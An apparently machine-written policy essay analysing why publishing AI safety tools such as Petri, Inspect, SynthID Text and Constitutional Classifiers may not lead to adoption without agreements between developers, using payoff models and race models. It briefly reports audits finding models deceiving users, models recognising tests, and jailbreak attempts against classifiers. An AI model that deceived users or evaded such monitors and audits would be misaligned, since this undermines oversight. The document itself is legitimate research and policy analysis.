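# What Publishing AI Safety Tools Cannot Achieve Without Agreement Between Developers

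## What a released safety tool supplies, and what it leaves missing

An AI safety tool is software, a dataset or a documented method that helps a developer test, monitor or restrict an AI system. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, publish such tools for anyone to use. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, also publish them. A release is unilateral when the publisher asks for nothing and gets no promise in return. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that part of the thinking behind Anthropic, the company he runs, was that other companies could adopt a safety technique once Anthropic had published it.

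A published safety tool can protect people only when a developer uses it as a safeguard. Using it can mean giving up money, computing power, product quality or time. Releasing a tool can reduce how much developers must give up, but whether rivals are willing to give up the rest depends partly on what they expect of one another.

### Four published tools

UK AISI released Inspect, a toolkit for building repeatable, multi-step tests of AI models, scoring them and keeping detailed logs, in May 2024. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports more than 200 ready-made tests in a companion collection and more than 240 contributors to the main code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has built its own testing platform on Inspect.

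Anthropic built Petri on Inspect and released it in October 2025. Petri automates audits that search for bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception or flattery. An auditor model creates a scenario and exchanges messages with the target, the model being tested. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it. At release, Petri came with 111 short scenario descriptions and 36 scoring dimensions, and Anthropic tried it on 14 models (*Petri*, 2025). Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the home page of the current version, lists more than 170 scenarios and 38 dimensions.

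A different kind of tool screens content while a product is running. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two free models that classify messages as acceptable or unacceptable. Older classifiers learn this distinction from thousands of labelled examples, so adding a rule requires retraining. A company using gpt-oss-safeguard instead gives the model a policy written in ordinary language along with the message, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning.

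SynthID Text, from Google DeepMind, marks text as machine-made. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several plausible candidates for the next one. SynthID Text biases that choice using a list of secret numbers, the keys, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers cannot see but a detector can find. The method does not require retraining the model, according to Google's *SynthID*. The pattern survives light editing, but thorough rewriting or translation weakens it badly.

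### From download to use

Petri shows how much work remains after a safety tool is released. A rival developer can install it with one command and get the scenarios, the scoring rubric, a transcript viewer and the documentation. Anthropic's researchers once spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models depend on their written reasoning, and with Petri they rebuilt it in about 15 minutes.

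The rival must then choose which models will act as auditor and judge. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends the strongest available model as judge, because weak judges produce noise that can hide real differences between targets. The auditor usually uses the most tokens, since it rereads the whole conversation at every turn. A full default run, with up to 30 turns per scenario, takes a few hours and requires "a non-trivial API spend", as Meridian Labs calls the fees for using commercial models. The choice of judge also affects the result. Anthropic found signs that GPT-5, acting as judge, rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did.

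Adopters also have to supply staff time. Current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios, so people have to write them. People also have to read a sample of transcripts to check the judge, and remove clues that reveal the test, such as messages dated 2024 in a conversation with a much newer model. According to Anthropic, an add-on to the third version of Petri can run tests with the target's real system prompt (its standing instructions) and the real software around it, but an adopter has to supply both from its own product. For large-scale testing, UK AISI also lists a place to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to model providers, and the computing power to host models. It says that every team attempting serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch, and it published its engineering playbook to spare others some of that work.

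After the audit, the developer has a set of scores and must decide what to do about them. It may retrain the model, delay the launch, or ship anyway. A delay could easily cost more than the audit did, and Petri being free does not reduce that cost.

Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral. When it did so, it cited UK AISI as an outside user that had made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. This is good evidence that a public evaluator uses Petri, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's competitors do.

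### Why published knowledge is close to a public good

Economists call something a public good when one party's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate as an example and contrasts public goods with three other kinds. An oil reserve is a private good because its owner can keep others out and each barrel burned is gone. A satellite network is a club good because many people can use it at once but the operator can exclude others. Ocean fish are a common good because they are hard to fence off and easy to exhaust.

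Published safety knowledge falls into nearly the same category as the climate in this scheme. One company can use Inspect without limiting another's use of it. OpenAI's licence for gpt-oss-safeguard lets anyone use, modify and deploy it, and OpenAI could hardly recall the copies in circulation.

A developer needs more than published knowledge to use a safety tool. Petri runs on models that other companies sell, and those companies may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, as audits for harmful behaviour tend to do. Part of SynthID Text also has to stay secret. Google tells adopters to store their watermark settings privately, because anyone who had them could forge the watermark.

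Safety itself, meaning a low risk that AI systems cause serious harm, is also a public good, but it is much harder to supply. Blomquist and colleagues give the standard reason: a safety measure benefits everyone, while the company that takes it bears the whole cost. Each company can therefore free-ride on the safety that others pay for. A developer that has already built a testing tool for its own models gives up fairly little by posting the code. Running the tests properly, on every model and under a launch deadline, is a recurring expense for each developer, and the temptation to free-ride is strongest here.

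### What a release does supply

A released safety tool first supplies knowledge, in the form of a working method that a rival would otherwise have to discover. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose a version of SynthID Text, another frontier developer's method, to mark the output of its Claude models.

A released tool usually saves its users work as well as giving them knowledge. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, gave up its internal testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that Apollo thought would have taken months to build.

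A released tool also lets outsiders examine a developer's models without permission, if the models are on sale. Anthropic's first trial of Petri covered competitors' products and reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Anyone who doubts the findings can rerun the scenarios. Anthropic was judging its rivals with its own tool, which helps to explain why it later wanted Petri to have a neutral owner.

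Shared software also makes a common method of measurement possible. When UK AISI published its collection of Inspect tests in 2024, it listed the lack of shared measurement standards among the difficulties evaluators face. Common code reduces this problem but does not remove it. Meridian Labs warns that changing the scoring rubric between two runs invalidates the comparison, and any Petri user can change the rubric. Two companies could therefore both report a Petri audit but have measured different things.

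### Four goods that a release leaves missing

In a collective action problem, each party does what suits it best on its own, and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) applied the idea to AI companies. Each might prefer to compete with safe products, yet believe it cannot accept the delay because another company would reach the market first. The paper lists five conditions that make such a problem easier to solve: companies trust one another to reciprocate, share the gains from safe development, lose little if another company defects, gain little by defecting themselves, and would all suffer from a failure. Cheaper precautions help reduce the temptation to defect. To build trust, OpenAI recommended other measures, including public commitments and openness about the resources each company puts into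 safety.

Those are coordination goods, which benefit developers but exist only if several of them act or commit together. A common watermark would be another. Google's documentation says that models that divide text into tokens in the same way can share watermark settings and a detector, but the companies have to arrange that between them. As of October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered its own detector to approved organisations, so a newspaper that wanted to check a suspicious article against both would have had to apply to each company.

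A mutual commitment is a promise that one developer makes in exchange for another's. For example, two companies might agree to hold back any model that fails a certain audit, each on condition that the other does the same. A company that downloads the audit software has promised nothing, and OpenAI says that developers decide "how, if at all" to use the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard. A public pledge by a single company isn't a mutual commitment either. Anthropic has decided to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and records. Amodei describes this decision as voluntary and unilateral, and it did not depend on any other company doing the same.

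Simultaneous adoption means that rivals start using a safeguard at about the same time, so that no company is at a disadvantage in the meantime. Watermarking shows why this matters. OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. People do not always do what they tell a survey, but a company could hardly ignore the figure, and releasing free watermarking code does not remove the risk of losing users to a rival that leaves its text unmarked.

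The law did change. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that the rule began to apply on 2 August 2026 and that systems already on the market have until 2 December. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reported that Anthropic and several other major providers were adding watermarks to comply. OpenAI followed in October with its own method, switched on by default only in the EU, where it said it could learn from real use before going further. Google had been offering SynthID Text as open-source code since at least April 2025. This sequence suggests that the code was not the main thing missing. It doesn't show whether the common date or the legal obligation led providers to add watermarks,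 because the Act introduced both at once.

Developers also lack a shared risk threshold, an agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. Two companies could run the same Petri audit with the same judge and both get 4 out of 10 for deception, yet one might retrain its model and the other launch. Neither would have misread the result, because Petri has no pass mark. Anthropic says that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, though differences between models are informative, and it encourages users to set their own definitions and thresholds. This is sensible advice for a research tool, but it means Petri can help show whether a new model deceives more than the last one, not how much deception is too much. OpenAI likewise designed gpt-oss-safeguard so that each developer draws its own lines.

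Finally, a developer may want assurance that its rivals bear a comparable burden for safety. OpenAI uses an internal tool related to gpt-oss-safeguard to check its products' output, and it reported in 2025 that this kind of checking had taken as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. A competitor that downloads the public version learns how the method works, but not whether OpenAI still devotes anything like that share to it. OpenAI likewise cannot tell from a download whether the competitor screens every message, a small sample or none.

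### Knowledge, assurance and enforcement problems

How much these gaps matter depends on why a safeguard is not yet in use. Sometimes the problem is a lack of knowledge, because developers do not know how to build the safeguard or cannot yet build it cheaply. For example, models can often detect that they are being tested, and researchers then cannot see how they behave the rest of the time. Even if every frontier developer signed a binding agreement to run only tests that models cannot recognise, they would still have to find out how to build them. Whoever makes progress can help all the others by publishing it.

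In an assurance problem, the method exists, and each developer would use it if confident that its rivals will, but not otherwise. OpenAI's 2019 paper mostly describes this situation when it says that companies are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that competitors will too. Good evidence about what rivals are doing may be enough to solve the problem, since no developer wants to be the exception.

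An enforcement problem is harder to solve. Each developer gains by skipping the safeguard whatever its rivals do, though all would be better off if all used it, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that the others are complying does not help, because a developer that skips the safeguard still gains. Solving the problem takes a penalty, or some other change in incentives, that removes this gain.

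The same safeguard can fall under either description, depending on the payoffs, which are calculated in the next section. If customers stop caring about watermarks once every major product marks its text, each company needs only to know that the others will watermark too. But Willison points out that people determined to cheat can switch to models that do not watermark, and the last company to hold out might gain all of those customers. A promise from the others would then make holding out more profitable. OpenAI surveyed users about what they would do if ChatGPT marked its text and a rival did not, but telling the two cases apart would require asking what they would do if every company except one marked its text.

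## When a cheaper safeguard is adopted without any agreement

A released tool makes a safeguard cheaper. A small model with two developers illustrates when the lower cost is enough for both to adopt the safeguard, which quantities matter, and how they interact. Its numbers do not estimate the cost or benefit of any real safeguard.

### Two developers and one safeguard

Two developers each choose whether to use the safeguard, without knowing what the other will choose. Using it costs the developer c but also brings it a benefit, b, such as more trust from customers or fewer lawsuits. Each developer receives a separate benefit, e, if its rival uses the safeguard, whether or not it uses the safeguard itself, because an accident at one AI company could damage public trust in the others.

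A developer that uses the safeguard while its rival skips it loses an amount d, perhaps because customers leave for a faster or less restricted product. A developer that skips the safeguard while its rival uses it gains an amount g. For now, g is smaller than d, which could happen if some customers who leave the safer product stop using such products altogether, or if the developer without the safeguard gets bad publicity.

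The table gives one developer's payoff in each case when b is 4, e is 5, d is 3 and g is 1.

| Outcome for one developer | Payoff | c = 6 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the safeguard | b + e − c | 3 | 7 | 8.5 |
| It uses the safeguard alone | b − c − d | −5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| It skips the safeguard alone | e + g | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both skip the safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Four ranges of cost

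If a developer expects its rival to skip the safeguard, using it yields b − c − d and skipping it yields 0, so the developer uses it only if c is below b − d, which is 1 here. If the developer expects its rival to use the safeguard, using it too yields b + e − c and skipping it yields e + g. The benefit e cancels out, so the developer uses the safeguard only if c is below b − g, which is 3. Both developers are better off if both use the safeguard than if neither does, as long as c is below b + e, which is 9.

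If the cost is below 1, each developer gains by using the safeguard whatever its rival does. A unilateral release that lowers the cost this far is therefore enough for the developers to adopt the safeguard without an agreement.

When the safeguard's cost is between 1 and 3, the developers face an assurance problem, in which each does best by matching the other's choice. At a cost of 2, a developer whose rival uses the safeguard gets 7 by using it too and 6 by skipping it, so once both use it, neither gains by stopping. If its rival skips the safeguard, a developer gets −1 by using it and 0 by skipping it. Two developers that start out skipping it can therefore continue indefinitely, although each would get 7 if both used it.

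When the safeguard costs between 3 and 9, the two developers face an enforcement problem. At a cost of 6, for example, each developer does better by skipping the safeguard whether its rival uses it (6 instead of 3) or not (0 instead of −5). Both therefore skip it and get 0, although each would get 3 if both used it.

If the safeguard costs each developer more than 9, the developers do not want it even jointly. At a cost of 10, for example, using it together would leave each of them with −1. People outside the two companies may still want it, because the payoffs leave out harm to everyone else. If the safeguard spared the public harm worth 15, society as a whole would gain a net 13. Neither developer would want to sign an agreement to use it, so achieving that gain would take a law or someone willing to pay.

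Now suppose that one developer publishes a tool that cuts the safeguard's cost from 6 to 2. If each developer expects the other to skip the safeguard, both will go on skipping it. The release is still progress, because it turns an enforcement problem into an assurance problem. At a cost of 6, a developer would skip the safeguard even if it were certain that its rival would adopt it, but at a cost of 2 that certainty would be enough to make it adopt the safeguard too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the paper behind OpenAI's article on the subject, notes that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance problem, but not the other way round.

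The size of a cost saving is a poor predictor of whether developers will adopt a safeguard without an agreement. A tool that cuts the cost from 1.2 to 0.9 leads both developers to adopt the safeguard on their own, while one that cuts it from 9 to 4 saves much more but still leaves them with an enforcement problem.

### How confident a developer has to be

In an assurance problem, each developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to use the safeguard. Call this probability p. On average, using the safeguard is worth

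p(b + e − c) + (1 − p)(b − c − d)

and skipping it is worth p(e + g), because nothing is gained when both skip. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the confidence at which the developer has no preference either way:

p = (d − (b − c)) / (d − g)

The numerator is the net loss from being safe alone. At a cost of 2, this loss is 1 and the denominator is 2, so a developer needs to believe its rival is at least 50% likely to comply. This threshold is 75% at a cost of 2.5 and 25% at a cost of 1.5, so each saving of 0.1 lowers it by five percentage points. Within this range, a cheaper tool can therefore make up for a lack of trust. Any confidence still needed has to come from evidence about what rivals are doing, which a tool does not supply.

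The requirement becomes much stricter with more rivals. Suppose a developer has five rivals, any one of which can inflict the whole loss d by skipping the safeguard. At a cost of 2, the developer needs a 50% chance that all five will comply. If their decisions are independent, each must be about 87% likely to comply, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. At 80% each, the chance that all five would comply is only 33%.

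The calculation makes the strong assumption that companies choose independently. AI companies watch one another closely, and if they tend to make the same choice, less confidence is needed in each. Less is also needed if a small rival could take only a few customers. The calculation also treats the choice as a single event, but companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more ways to reward and punish one another.

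### When the holdout gains as much as the safe developer loses

The analysis so far has assumed that a developer gains less from skipping the safeguard alone (g) than it loses from being safe alone (d). If g equals d, the boundaries b − d and b − g coincide and the assurance range disappears. With both at 3, a developer adopts the safeguard on its own at any cost below 1, and the enforcement problem starts just above that. The tool that cuts the cost from 6 to 2 then leaves the developers in the same trap as before, because skipping alone has a payoff of 8 and joining in has a payoff of 7.

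This case is quite plausible. If two developers compete for a fixed group of customers, one gains whatever the other loses, so reassuring each developer about its rival would not help.

If g is greater than d, reassuring a developer that its rival will use the safeguard can even do harm. Let d be 1 and g be 3, and keep the cost at 2. A developer that expects its rival to skip the safeguard now prefers to use it, because its payoff is then 1 instead of 0. A developer that expects its rival to use the safeguard prefers to skip it, because its payoff is then 8 instead of 7. One developer ends up using the safeguard while the other free-rides, and each would rather be the free-rider. Askell and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that in such games, more trust in the other side weakens the incentive to cooperate. The developer of the last major chatbot without a watermark could be in this position.

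### Five factors that make cooperation easier

The five conditions for cooperation that OpenAI listed in 2019 come from Askell and colleagues, who call them factors and derive them from a payoff table like the one above. They assume that a company cooperates when cooperating has a higher expected value than defecting, given the probability it assigns to the other side cooperating. Four of the factors each change one payoff, and the fifth is that probability.

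The next table starts from a cost of 2, where a developer needs confidence of 0.50, and improves one payoff at a time by 0.5.

| Factor | Change in the model | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | The developer's estimate of p rises | 0.50, but easier to reach |
| Shared Upside | Both using the safeguard pays 7.5 instead of 7 | 0.40 |
| Low Exposure | Using it alone loses 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.33 |
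| Low Advantage | Skipping it alone pays 5.5 instead of 6 | 0.40 |
| Shared Downside | Both skipping it loses 0.5 instead of nothing | 0.33 |

Cutting the cost by 0.5 lowers the required confidence to 0.25, a larger effect than any of these changes has. It improves both outcomes in which the developer uses the safeguard, so it increases Shared Upside and reduces exposure. OpenAI put cheaper precautions under Low Advantage, which describes the same saving from the point of view of a developer considering skipping them.

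Some of the other factors depend on rules or on product design. OpenAI gave lead-free solder as an example of Low Exposure. Electronics manufacturers had to adopt it to sell in the European Union, so a manufacturer that switched had little to fear from one that did not. OpenAI's example of Low Advantage was the USB connector. A company that departs from the standard gains little, because its product will not fit most devices. Omitting most AI safeguards carries no such penalty, since a chatbot works with the same software whether or not it has a content filter.

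Some shared benefits don't encourage developers to adopt a safeguard without an agreement. In the model, raising e from 5 to 10 leaves the confidence needed at 0.50, because a developer receives e whether or not it uses the safeguard. The top of the enforcement range rises from 9 to 14, so developers have more reason to want an agreement but no more reason to act without one. A benefit that depends on taking part, such as a safety label that only users of the safeguard can display, would be more useful. Shared Downside has a similar limit, because fear of an industry-wide scandal encourages a developer to act alone only if doing so would spare it some of the damage.

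Changes from outside the industry can also make a release sufficient. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, since they also gain by reaching the market early. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make those companies bear more of the cost of failures, which means a larger b in the model. If the threat of fines raised b from 4 to 6, the boundaries would become 3, 5 and 11, and both developers would adopt a safeguard costing 2 without any confidence in each other.

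We don't know how large d and g are for AI companies. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage in being first, but they also cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's work and mistakes. If that is true of AI, a company loses little by being safe alone, and releasing a safety tool will more often be enough without an agreement. When the leading companies are nearly level, a short delay can change their order, so skipping a safeguard becomes more tempting. Real developers can also use a safeguard partially or neglect it unintentionally, and a model with two choices leaves out both possibilities.

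### A safeguard that became much cheaper

The safety cost is the easiest quantity in the model to measure, and Anthropic has published figures for one safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI models that monitor conversations with Claude and block answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude may help with.

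*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, found that the first version of the safeguard added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. The safeguard also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which means it sometimes turned away people with harmless questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimated that it would add about 1% to computation if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. It needs less computation because it checks conversations in two stages. First, a probe screens every conversation by applying a simple formula to the numbers Claude computes internally as it writes. Claude computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.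 The probe passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the traffic in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to a larger classifier that reads both the question and the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the old system's separate check of the user's message with a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. This gave better protection but required 50% more computing power than the old safeguard. The final version required only 3.5% as much computing power as the old safeguard and was also harder to defeat. People paid to attack the systems found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new version, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one.

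The improvement in refusals is less clear. In the trial, the new system flagged 0.05% of traffic, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original. But Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. By that comparison, the new design reduced refusals by about a third, and the rest of the drop must have come from something other than the new design.

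In the model's terms, the computing part of c fell by about 96% within roughly a year. Whether c crossed a boundary depends on b, d and g, which neither publication estimates. The method is public, but a probe reads the internal computations of one particular AI model, so a rival would have to train a probe for its own model to get the same saving.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages, starting with a fast filter that detects whether a conversation is about biology. At least two frontier developers were therefore paying for a similar safeguard. The model predicts this if the cost was low enough for each to act alone, but also if both faced an assurance problem and each expected the other to comply. These explanations predict different behavior only if one company drops its filter. The other would then keep its own under the first explanation,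 but probably drop it under the second.

### Whether developers spend cheaper safety on speed

The payoff model treats the AI system as fixed and covers only the developer's choice of whether to add a safeguard. A developer that adds one could also launch sooner or build something more dangerous, a response called risk compensation. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of a serious accident with any given system. If the developer responds by launching a system that would be three times as likely to have such an accident without the safeguard, the chance of an accident is 50% higher than if it had launched the original system with no safeguard.

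The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, built an interactive model called the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. It asks users to imagine that researchers find a way to make many AI systems, though not all, behave as intended with little loss of performance, and that they tell every relevant company and government about it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough to make AI safe. Formal models of technology races give different answers, depending on what they allow developers to do with the improvement.

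*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and in this model a safeguard that holds teams back less always helps. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is ability minus safety, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, written here as h, measures how much a team minds losing. It is 0 if the team does not care who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

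Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Lowering safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × h, so the expected gain is xsh/μ. The price is a greater risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to x/n. The gain and the price are equal when

s = μ / (hn)

and if this comes to more than 1, teams choose full safety. With two fully hostile teams and μ at 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%.

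A tool that halves the speed lost for each unit of safety has the same effect as doubling μ, because reducing safety then gains a team only half as much of a lead. In the two-team example, this removes the risk entirely. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk falls as μ rises in every version of their model. In the model, however, full safety is always available and every team is trying to build the same kind of AI. No team can respond to a better tool by building something more dangerous, so the model leaves out much of the objection.

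The same paper found that knowing more about ability can increase the danger. For two fully hostile teams with μ at 2, its formulas give no risk when neither team knows anyone's ability, a 33% risk when each knows only its own, and a 42% risk when each also knows the other's. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite later work in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Both results concern how capable rivals are, whereas confidence, in the payoff model, concerns how careful they are.

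In Jensen and colleagues' model, systems can become harder to keep safe as they become more capable. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Safety rises with the computing power used for it at a rate α, performance rises at a rate β, and each gain in performance reduces safety at a rate θ. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2 to the power of α − θβ. With α and β both at 0.5, the odds improve by 19% if θ is 0.5 and worsen by 16% if θ is 1.5.

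For identical developers, cheaper computing power therefore makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. This applies only partly to safety tools, because developers can use computing power for either safety or performance, while a safety tool mainly makes safety cheaper. But a safety tool can also free up computing power. A developer that moved from the 2025 classifiers to the 2026 version would save nearly a fifth of the computing power it had been using to run its model, and could use all of that saving to improve performance.

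Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as desired, because that developer gets far enough ahead to win while still being careful. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. A public release offers its saving to every developer, so it does not create such a lead.

Risk compensation appears most clearly in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary. It concerns two states, not companies, racing to deploy a technology such as an AI weapon. Either state can cause a disaster that harms both. Each state learns more about the technology over time, and at any point it can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster.

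In one of the draft's examples, one state is ahead, enmity is fairly low and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most capable version carries a 21% risk, both states can settle on waiting, and they deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If research lowers the 21% risk to 16%, both deploy the most capable version immediately. The example's probabilities imply a total risk of disaster of about 4% before the improvement and 17% after it.

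Further improvements do reduce the total risk, because the states are already deploying the most capable version and have nothing more dangerous to switch to. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals will probably deploy their most powerful technology anyway. Improvements are more likely to backfire between milder rivals, who had been holding back out of caution. Their draft suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially, or should focus on making less powerful versions safer so that states choose those instead.

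None of these models uses data on how AI companies responded to a released tool, so they show that the objection can be correct but not how often it is. The objection is strongest when a developer is holding back a dangerous system because of the risk to itself, and a new tool removes only part of that risk. It is weak when the developer would have launched the system anyway.

A developer could also help others only if they show restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides keep to the pact without outside enforcement because each is better off in it. A developer that has already published a discovery can no longer offer it in such an exchange.

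## Whether one developer's example brings the others along

A developer that publishes a safety tool and asks for nothing in return can still influence its rivals by using the tool itself. Rivals may see that the tool works, that customers accept it, and that the developer has not fallen behind.

Publishing a tool makes it available to any developer, but some may start using it years after others. People who believe in leading by example expect other developers to follow, and to do so soon enough that the leader can wait for them.

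### The race to the top

Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for showing that responsible practices are possible and spreading them through the industry with "market-like forces". He is not describing a race to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

One developer can influence others by publishing techniques they can copy, and also through recruitment. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a particular responsible practice. He asks each one who accepts to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. A company that publishes detailed analyses of its risks also helps the public, and so lawmakers, oversee the whole industry.

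The recruitment argument is the most interesting of these because it goes beyond what a free tool can do. A tool makes a safeguard less expensive to adopt, but candidates who turn down jobs at a developer without the safeguard also make it more expensive for that developer to hire. That expense could be large, since Anthropic's competitors pay top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), an essay critical of Amodei. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and outsiders cannot check his claim because he calls the practice "X" and does not name the companies that copied it.

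He also admits that a leading company can more easily get others to follow its example, but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. He thinks the strategy still works for a company that is behind, though less well.

Anthropic has since tried to set an example that requires more sacrifice. In a post of 30 November 2026, which Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduced, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He said he was describing such steps because he hoped others would find them useful. OpenAI has tried to set an example by sharing information. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures that November on how its models' initial training had improved over time, and called on other developers to do the same.

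### Documents and conduct

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund. Many of them modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Lawmakers also drew on the frameworks for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

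This is an impressive record for a document that no other company had to copy. Without the early frameworks, legislators would have had less to work from. Unlike an example, a law also covers the companies that ignored the example, and it sets a date by which they must all comply.

However, the most visible thing that spread was a type of document, the framework. Writing one is easy compared with following it later, when a model crosses a threshold and the developer may have to delay a launch or pay for better security. The number of frameworks doesn't show how many companies would do so. In 2026, Anthropic itself dropped its implied promise to pause, and Williams and Freund say they had already thought it unlikely that the company would pause. They also worry that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

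Writing a framework into law does not guarantee that a developer will follow its strongest policy. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints about Anthropic's policy work appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the framework weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally. Amodei replied by listing costly choices Anthropic had made, including filtering biological content very aggressively, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

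There are some signs that conduct spreads too. In March 2026, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in the structured way Anthropic did in its new Risk Reports. Around the end of November, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, praised risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google for often revealing things that embarrassed the companies. He may not mean exactly the same kind of report, but the practice seems to have spread within nine months. He adds that he does not know how to specify such a report so that it would be hard for a determined company to game.

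Developers can copy a promise faster than they carry it out, as happened with embedded evaluators. Amodei proposed these evaluators in September 2026 as part of a plan to slow AI development, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his plan within 48 hours. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to admit the evaluators. But Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

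### What the critics dispute

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in order to lead the race to the top on safety, which encourages rivals to do both. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks getting rivals to adopt them doesn't justify encouraging those rivals to race to superintelligence, especially since Amodei concedes that a company need not be first to set an example.

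The strength of this argument depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, which nobody has measured. If they would have moved just as fast without Anthropic, the safeguards they copy from it are a net gain.

Mowshowitz also doubts that what candidates say reliably shows what they care about. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise one of its practices to get the job, which gives the company they turn down a false impression of how much recruits care about that practice. He thinks the results are usually good anyway. A more serious limitation is that candidates can cite only what they can see from outside. They know whether a company has published a framework but rarely whether it follows one, so this pressure probably does more to make companies publish frameworks than to make them follow them.

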